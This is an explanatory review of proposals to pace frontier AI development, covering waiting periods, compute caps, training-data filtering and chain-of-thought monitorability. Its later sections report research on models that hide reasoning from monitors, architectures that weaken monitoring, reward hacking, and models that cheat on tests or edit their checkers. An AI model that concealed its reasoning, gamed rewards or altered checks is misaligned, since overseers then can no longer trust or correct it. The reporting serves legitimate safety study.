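Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the main passages of Amodei's November essay on waiting periods. Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in AI research. At one end, models write code to filter training data, which has been routine for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this, and that companies should not let it.

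To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier and rules out only research aimed at improving capabilities, so the company can presumably still use the new model for safety research during that time.

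The delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is a separate measure. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days afterward, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults in more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already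 causing damage.

Under this proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay, and developers could use them as soon as training resumed.

### The modelled delays

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that maintains a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. He used the model to estimate how each measure would affect two milestones. At the first, AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. At the second, it can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so their results don't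 independently confirm Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
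| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The waits cause fairly short delays because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Later milestones are delayed longer because each round of research starts from a model that the previous wait had already held back.

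The six-week pretraining delay affects the modelled dates even less than the 14-day wait, although it is three times as long. Anthropic's researchers keep their current models and can go on improving their methods during the delay, so the later run can start from better methods. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait would recur with every new frontier model. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. This doesn't show whether six weeks was enough to secure the weights, which was one reason for the delay.

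### A simple model of a wait

Let C(t) be the capability of the newest model at time t, and suppose that research advances in proportion to the capability of the best model researchers may use. If they can use the newest model at once, capability grows at a steady rate k. If they must wait for a time L, then

dC/dt = k · C(t − L)

Steady growth at a rate r means that C(t) is proportional to e^(rt). Substituting this into the equation gives

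r = k · e^(−rL)

The factor e^(−rL) is the permitted model's capability as a share of the newest model's. The table shows how much different waits reduce the growth rate, counting 60 days as a sixth of a year. The nine-month column corresponds to an earlier AI Futures Project idea, which annawang's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

| k (per year) | Doubling time without a wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 9 months |
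|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 4% | 13% | 18% | 37% |
| 5 | 51 days | 15% | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 20 | 13 days | 38% | 67% | 73% | 87% |

With a 60-day wait, researchers work with a model that is 87% as capable as the newest one when k is 1, and a third as capable when k is 20. A fixed wait therefore takes away a larger share of growth as the improvement loop speeds up. In this equation, the wait lowers the growth rate without capping capability.

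Measured in days, the effect is reversed, and the fastest loop loses the least time. Once growth has settled at its new rate, a 60-day wait adds about 260 days to each hundredfold gain in capability when k is 1, 220 days when k is 5 and 170 days when k is 20. But the loop with k = 20 would need only 84 days for that gain without the wait, so the wait triples its time.

Longer waits also add less delay per day. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. At the 60-day rate, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably need to be longer than that, because the rate keeps falling. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

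The equation leaves out people and computing power, which also contribute to research and would still be available during a waiting period. If AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, as Tadepalli argues, a wait would slow research less than the table suggests. The equation also holds k constant, but k might rise or fall as the easiest improvements run out or AI takes over more of the work.

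### Capping research compute

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. In their example without a cap, capabilities use 66% of a company's compute and customers use 19%. In their example with pacing, capabilities fall to 20% and customers rise to 51%.

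Rough arithmetic shows where a delay of this size could come from. Cutting the share of compute for capabilities from 66% to 15% divides that compute by 4.4. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a projection in which a company's total compute grows by 180% a year. At that rate, the company would return to its old amount of capabilities compute after about 17 months. By this estimate, a cap on the share of compute causes a roughly fixed lag, because the permitted amount keeps growing with the company's total compute. A cap on the absolute amount would become tighter relative to the company's resources every year.

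Cutting compute slows research less than proportionally. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks. This estimate implies that research speed scales roughly with the square root of compute, so a 4.4-fold cut in compute would roughly halve it.

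A cap that halves the growth rate does so from the start. According to the lag equation, a 60-day wait matches that effect if capability would otherwise double every 30 days, exceeds it if doubling would be faster, and falls short if it would be slower. elifland and romeo also expect caps to slow progress immediately and lags to have longer-term benefits. They tentatively consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better overall, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

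Auditors would need detailed records to enforce a cap. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every computing job, classify it, and publish its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. Auditors could use the same records to check whether a company was observing a waiting period.

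Any work that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but some safety research would then compete with capability research for the same 15%.

Companies could still cheat by misclassifying jobs or using unaudited computers. Larsen and Dean say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. They also think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

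### How much rests on the forecasts

Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait use assumptions he calls generous, namely that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If each new model were compared only with the one just before it, developers might make large gains through a series of small upgrades without ever triggering a wait. annawang's version avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small upgrades add up. The figures for the 14-day wait likewise assume that it continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

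All of Lifland's estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on a baseline that changed sharply in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group member who previously expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

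ronbodkin's version of the forecasting model shows how much can depend on one assumption. It separates two kinds of research judgement: choosing small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, and choosing measures of success that reflect real value. AI can practise the first because each large training run provides feedback, but the second is harder to measure and so harder to learn. In ronbodkin's baseline, AI improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast as at the first, and the white-collar milestone arrives in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, it arrives in June 2027.

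That 20-month difference between forecast dates is larger than any of the modelled delays. But an error in the baseline shifts the dates with and without a wait in the same direction, so much of it may cancel out when forecasters subtract one date from the other to estimate the delay. In the lag equation, a twentyfold change in k changes the extra time for a hundredfold gain only from 170 to 260 days. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the forecast dates, provided the forecasting model is right about how research depends on AI.

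### When only some developers wait

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a wait can seriously set back one company even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Suppose two companies have a k of 5, the leader is three months ahead, and only the leader waits 60 days before using each new model in research. According to the lag equation, the rival catches up in about seven months. If the leader waits 14 days instead, the rival takes about 20 months. Once the rival catches up, the leader's wait no longer delays the most capable AI in the world. Both figures assume that the companies don't learn from each other and that the rival never slows down.

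*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build ever better AI. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage, d, to both players. If neither starts, both get 0. The table shows one player's result in each case.

| Expected damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | What self-interested players do |
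|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| d = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start, and both lose |
| d = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| d = 3/2, but a second start adds no damage | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Both start or neither does |

With d at 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither started. A promise by one player to hold back would not change the other's choice, so they would need an enforceable agreement. With d at 3/2, a player who starts harms itself, so holding back makes sense even if the other player doesn't.

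In the last row, one runaway process would do all the damage, so a second would make nothing worse. A player who expects the other to start may as well start too, but a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because they expect the other to, a habit that began when candles were small and harmless. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press ahead out of habit. In this version of the game, a credible public commitment could change both players' choices.

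The game is only a rough model of waiting periods, because real companies choose how fast to go as well as whether to start, and they can respond to each other over time. It also doesn't specify the size of the damage, and Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate it.

The same problem arises between countries. Parrack argues that the United States can pace its AI development because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. It could use part of that extra compute for safety and still match China's research speed, and even at equal capability it could run about nine times as many AI workers. Slower development might also avoid setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

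Whether this advantage would offset a slowdown depends on the size of the slowdown. Parrack puts a leading US company's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. If a cap limited the US company to using 15% of its compute for capabilities, it would have about 80% as much capabilities compute as an uncapped Chinese company that used 66% of its compute that way. A 19% cap would make them equal. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its companies' compute while the United States could not, if export controls failed, or if the United States misjudged its lead and fell behind.

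Lifland is less optimistic about the US acting alone, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that American restraint would also slow China somewhat, because the US models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable.

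Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Several critics think his alternative is far too weak. Häggström calculates that if AI is six generations from the point of no return, 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He assumes no progress during each wait, which is generous to Anthropic, and Gould and Bostock estimate a gain of only 37 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60–90 days but won't adopt them unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

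In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a middle course in which one company stops capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others don't follow. This limits what the company loses by going first, but it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

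## Do safety requirements lead developers to build a different kind of system?

Waiting periods and compute limits affect when developers can build a system, but hardly affect what kind they build. Other requirements concern the system itself. For example, a developer might have to put safeguards around a finished model, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or build only systems whose reasoning people can read.

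### Safeguards around a finished model

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the safeguards worked in the first such pair. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests were harmless. Anthropic had made the safeguards cautious so that it could release the model quickly, and it later updated the biology safeguards to redirect fewer harmless requests.

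The two versions can get different test scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. The model's skills are still there, since the weights are identical, but someone who tested only Fable might mistake the lower score for the damage that safety training sometimes does to a model's skills.

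Safeguards like these have little effect on what later generations can do. A developer's own staff can use the unrestricted model to build its successor, and the safeguards don't affect the successor's weights. Outsiders are affected more, because a biologist without access to Mythos may get a weaker model's answers, which could slow research outside the company.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

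Filtering the training data changes the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers and other documents on the subject. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a small classifier then determined whether to remove it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

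A stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a final stage that used more specialised text. The version with the classifier removed only 5.0% from the final stage, so the classifier would have kept almost half of what the stronger version removed there.

When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were less capable than other open models of the same size.

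Later training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge. Retraining on the kind of material that had been removed worked slowly, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of it, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after training. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for such retraining would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the missing information is the reason the filtered models relearn slowly.

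Users can get around the filter without retraining the model by supplying documents that contain the missing knowledge. The filtered models lacked that knowledge but could still interpret text, so they answered questions well when given the relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

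Filtering also seems to work only against harms that depend on knowledge. In earlier experiments by other researchers, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn towards bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

### How a filter affects larger models

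The evidence suggests that a filter causes a widening lag in the filtered subject, rather than putting every model behind by the same amount of training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data to keep the harmless parts of each document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in compute. The token filter slightly weakened the model in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

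At the 180% annual growth rate in ronbodkin's projection, a company would need about eight and a half years to increase its compute 7,000-fold. But the slowdown was greater in larger models, so making up for the filter with extra compute alone might take longer.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose that a model's error on the filtered subject falls in proportion to C^(−a) without the filter and C^(−b) with it, where C is training compute and b is smaller than a. Ignoring constants, a filtered model trained with compute C matches an unfiltered one trained with C^(b/a). The filter therefore slows learning by a factor of

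C^(1 − b/a)

If b is 80% of a, every hundredfold increase in compute makes this factor about 2.5 times larger. The model keeps improving at the subject, but at a lower growth rate.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well models of different sizes predicted the effects of mutations. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The larger the filtered model, therefore, the more its mix of skills differed from that of an unfiltered model of the same size.

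The change was easy to reverse. Retraining on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost under $80 in computing for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

Two newer methods make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model on medical text took 20 times as much retraining as it did with the filter alone. General skills declined slightly, although performance in biology fell more. Even so, the retraining took only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in the original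 training.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead collects hazardous knowledge in certain parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised components called experts. The developer then removes the experts that hold this knowledge before releasing the model. In one test, a model treated this way scored 55.0% on questions about hazardous biology after ordinary further training, compared with 82.0% for a model treated with unlearning and 84.5% for the untreated model. Maiwald and colleagues note that such methods can produce two models from one training run, with the complete one reserved for trusted users. The result would resemble Fable and Mythos, except that the public model would lack the knowledge altogether.

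All these methods redirect capability only in the chosen subject, and only while developers keep using them. A developer that trains its next model from scratch can put the missing data back. Knowledge of pathogens also helps little in designing AI systems, so a model without it could still write code and run experiments to help develop its successor. A filter that removed knowledge of machine learning would affect the improvement cycle far more, but it would also remove much of what developers want from the model.

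### Reasoning that people can read

A requirement can also restrict how a model thinks. A second model can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour before the reasoning model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why such checks can work.

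Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a fixed series of layers each time they write a token. A later layer can pass its results back to an earlier one only if the model writes them down and reads them again. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence, the model needs at least ten passes and has to write down intermediate results between them. People can usually follow these notes because the model first learned to write from human text.

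Keeping the notes readable could rule out several otherwise attractive choices. Korbak and colleagues name four main threats:

- much longer reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary English
- rewards for the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive
- training that makes final answers look good, because the same weights also write the reasoning
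- architectures that reason internally, in lists of numbers instead of words

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks developers to measure how well a monitor can follow each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might, for instance, go back to an earlier checkpoint or reject a new architecture. The paper doesn't propose banning training methods or architectures that could make reasoning harder to monitor. It also warns that a firm promise to preserve today's chains of thought could block better safety methods, since rewarding good reasoning directly might make models safer.

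*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that for developers to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, the most advanced systems "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". Developers might have to intervene in training to keep the reasoning readable, or train a second model to translate it.

### What readable reasoning costs

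Every token of reasoning takes computing power, so developers have an incentive to train models to reason more briefly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in this way and then tried to restore the monitorability lost in the process. Another model scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person could understand it and whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer.

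| Test | Score before shortening | Score after | Share of the loss restored | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

On the science questions, giving up a fifth of the savings recovered more than half of the lost monitorability. The models' accuracy on the other two tests stayed the same or improved. The trade-off was worse in mathematics, where giving up more than a quarter of the savings recovered less than a quarter of the lost monitorability.

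Their method samples several chains of thought for the same question and rewards a chain when it makes its own answer more predictable. For a one-token answer, the reward is

ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that answer after all the sampled reasoning)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. If both probabilities are 0.5, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help a monitor predict the answer. A separate limit discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought, so that it doesn't develop a private code.

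Anwar and colleagues also tested a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing this in its reasoning. After they trained it, a monitor caught 37% of the cheating, up from 1%, and the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

These figures don't include the capability lost by giving up a better architecture. To estimate that loss, a developer would have to train two otherwise similar models with different architectures and compare what they could do. At the frontier this would be very expensive, and a company that did it would have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

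### Do developers still hold to it?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models still had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which would make it harder for them to hide their intentions from a monitor.

In September, the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Greenblatt and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues. In it, they had asked developers to report this kind of change (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears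 to think without showing its work*).

According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. If the 100-layer model looped four times, it could do 400 steps in each pass and finish the 1,000-step problem in three passes instead of ten, so it would have far fewer intermediate results to write down.

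Models may become harder to monitor even without a new architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki also co-wrote, found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base models are better at predicting text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

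If OpenAI is right, a strict requirement for readable reasoning might barely constrain today's models but would eventually limit how good a base model could be, as well as which architecture it used. The effect would be weaker if the most dangerous tasks also became harder, because a model that can do 400 steps internally still has to write something down for a task that needs 10,000. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require long reasoning, but they leave open whether all of them do.

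Developers have done part of what the 2025 paper asked for. OpenAI has studied monitorability and published results, but it still expects monitorability to decline. draganover writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

### How an early choice can lock in

A design that developers choose early can last because engineers write software for it, collect data that suits it and learn how to fix its faults. A rival design then has to compete with this accumulated work.

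Suppose a new architecture would by itself make a model 20% more capable, but the tools, data and expertise built around the old one add 50%. If none of this carries over, the new system reaches 1.2 and the old one 1.5, so a developer loses capability by switching. If 80% carries over, the new system reaches 1.2 × 1.4, or 1.68, and the developer gains by switching. The two systems are equally capable when 50% carries over. A looped transformer is still a transformer, so most existing tools probably work with it, and lock-in does little to protect readable reasoning from a switch to this design. Switching would be harder for an architecture that shared less with today's models.

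Safety tools can make it harder to switch to a different kind of system if a company can't release a model without them. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says it has so far relied partly on chains of thought. A developer that gave up readable reasoning would have to rebuild part of such a case. But monitoring tools don't make a model more capable, so they matter little in a purely commercial comparison.

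A developer's choice can spread to later models and other companies through training data. For example, a model trained on an older model's reasoning may inherit the older model's ability to control what it reveals. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering or manipulating public data can influence other developers' models without those developers' knowledge. If many developers used the same filtered collection and nobody kept the original, they would have to collect the missing knowledge again to restore it.

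Choices made before a model's first training run can also outlast attempts to correct them. Rathi and Radford argue that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard. Every product built on that model then depends on later safeguards to control the capability until the developer trains a new base model.

### When the more competitive technique wins

The opposite view is that developers eventually adopt any technique that gives them a large enough advantage, whatever they first intended. A company that refuses the technique loses customers to one that uses it, just as a company can lose its lead if it alone waits before using its new models. On this view, safety requirements that put developers at a large disadvantage are temporary, and developers end up with the same design they would have reached without them.

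Astra is the best example so far, if the reports are right. Leading researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned about such architectures in 2025, and about a year later OpenAI was reportedly using one. One case doesn't show that every company will follow, or how much of Astra's performance comes from its architecture.

Data filtering faces much less competitive pressure. It uses under 1% of training compute and removes knowledge that few customers need, so a company gains little by abandoning it. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have said they filter out harmful content, but none has given precise details. Safeguards around a finished model are also easy to keep, because a developer can loosen them when they annoy too many customers.

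Readable reasoning would be more likely to last if every leading developer had to preserve it, since none would then fall behind the others by doing so. Such a rule would need a minimum standard that an inspector could check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a test of whether reasoning is legible and complete that is easy to run and could be a starting point. But a model can write a clear and apparently complete explanation while doing other reasoning internally, and Korbak and colleagues say it is still unclear how much monitorability is enough to ensure safety.

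## Can a safety requirement make the end result better?

A safety limit can't raise the highest score a learner could earn, but it can improve the result people get, because the score usually stands in for something harder to measure. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives the example of a simulated cleaning agent that could raise its score by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

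### How far to push a flawed measure

Training a language model for too long against a reward model lowers the real quality of its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can go before that happens. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then optimised GPT-3 models against these imperfect copies. Because the large reward model could score any answer, they could track the "true" reward as well as the copies' scores.

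The true reward rose at first and then fell. When a model wrote many answers and kept the one that the stand-in scored highest, the results closely fitted

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models respond. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

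| Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

A developer who stops at a distance of 5 gains 2.5, while one who continues to 10 ends up with a model no better than the original. A limit at 5 therefore beats no limit, but a limit at 2 falls as far short of the best result as a limit at 8. These values of α and β are only illustrative. A developer would have to pick the best of about 200 billion answers to reach a distance of 5 by this method, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000.

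For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that don't train a separate reward model.

The right limit depends on the quality of the measure. Gao and colleagues found that β fell as reward models got larger. If β halves to 0.05 in the example, the peak moves to a distance of 10 and the true reward there is 5. A developer who kept the old limit of 5, which used to prevent a loss, would now get only 3.75.

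Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing distance during training. At any given distance, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Finding the right limit

Developers often combine several rewards, and each can stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply resembled what a person had written, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality.

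Training on either reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value where quality peaked the "proxy point". When they combined the two rewards, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so a developer can't set each limit in isolation.

In one version of their method, the model had to bring each reward to its proxy point and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Lagrange multipliers adjusted the weight on each reward during training. The constrained approach improved the evaluation scores, but locating the proxy points requires some measurements of true quality. A developer can't find them from the stand-in alone, because true quality may start to fall while the stand-in is still improving, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

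More human feedback makes a looser limit safe, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on KL divergence (the square of d), M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. The KL limit restricts the gain when K is smaller than the logarithm. When the logarithm is smaller, the shortage of feedback restricts it, and optimising further risks making the model worse.

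They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If p is ignored, that 500-fold increase in feedback roughly doubles the sensible value of K and raises the possible gain by about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

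Developers can also collect fresh feedback between rounds of training. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β · d · ln k to the true reward. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. By this formula, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

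The gains also shrank in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, and a little over-optimisation remained after the last round. At large distances from the original model, the true reward of first-round models fell below zero, while fourth-round models that had restarted from the original stayed above zero. Fresh measurements in each improvement cycle can therefore let developers optimise further before quality falls.

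Optimisation can amplify errors in a safety check, just as it can in a reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this problem in filters that wrongly accept some unsafe answers. Suppose 2% of the answers that pass a filter are unsafe, and the reward model scores these above all the others. A model that writes one accepted answer is unsafe 2% of the time, but one that picks the highest-scoring of 100 accepted answers is unsafe 87% of the time.

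### When models learn to cheat

Automatic tests can also reward cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models a set of numbers and asked them to write an expression that reached a target. The models could also edit the problem or the program that checked their answer. The researchers could easily calculate the true result, but they kept it out of the training reward.

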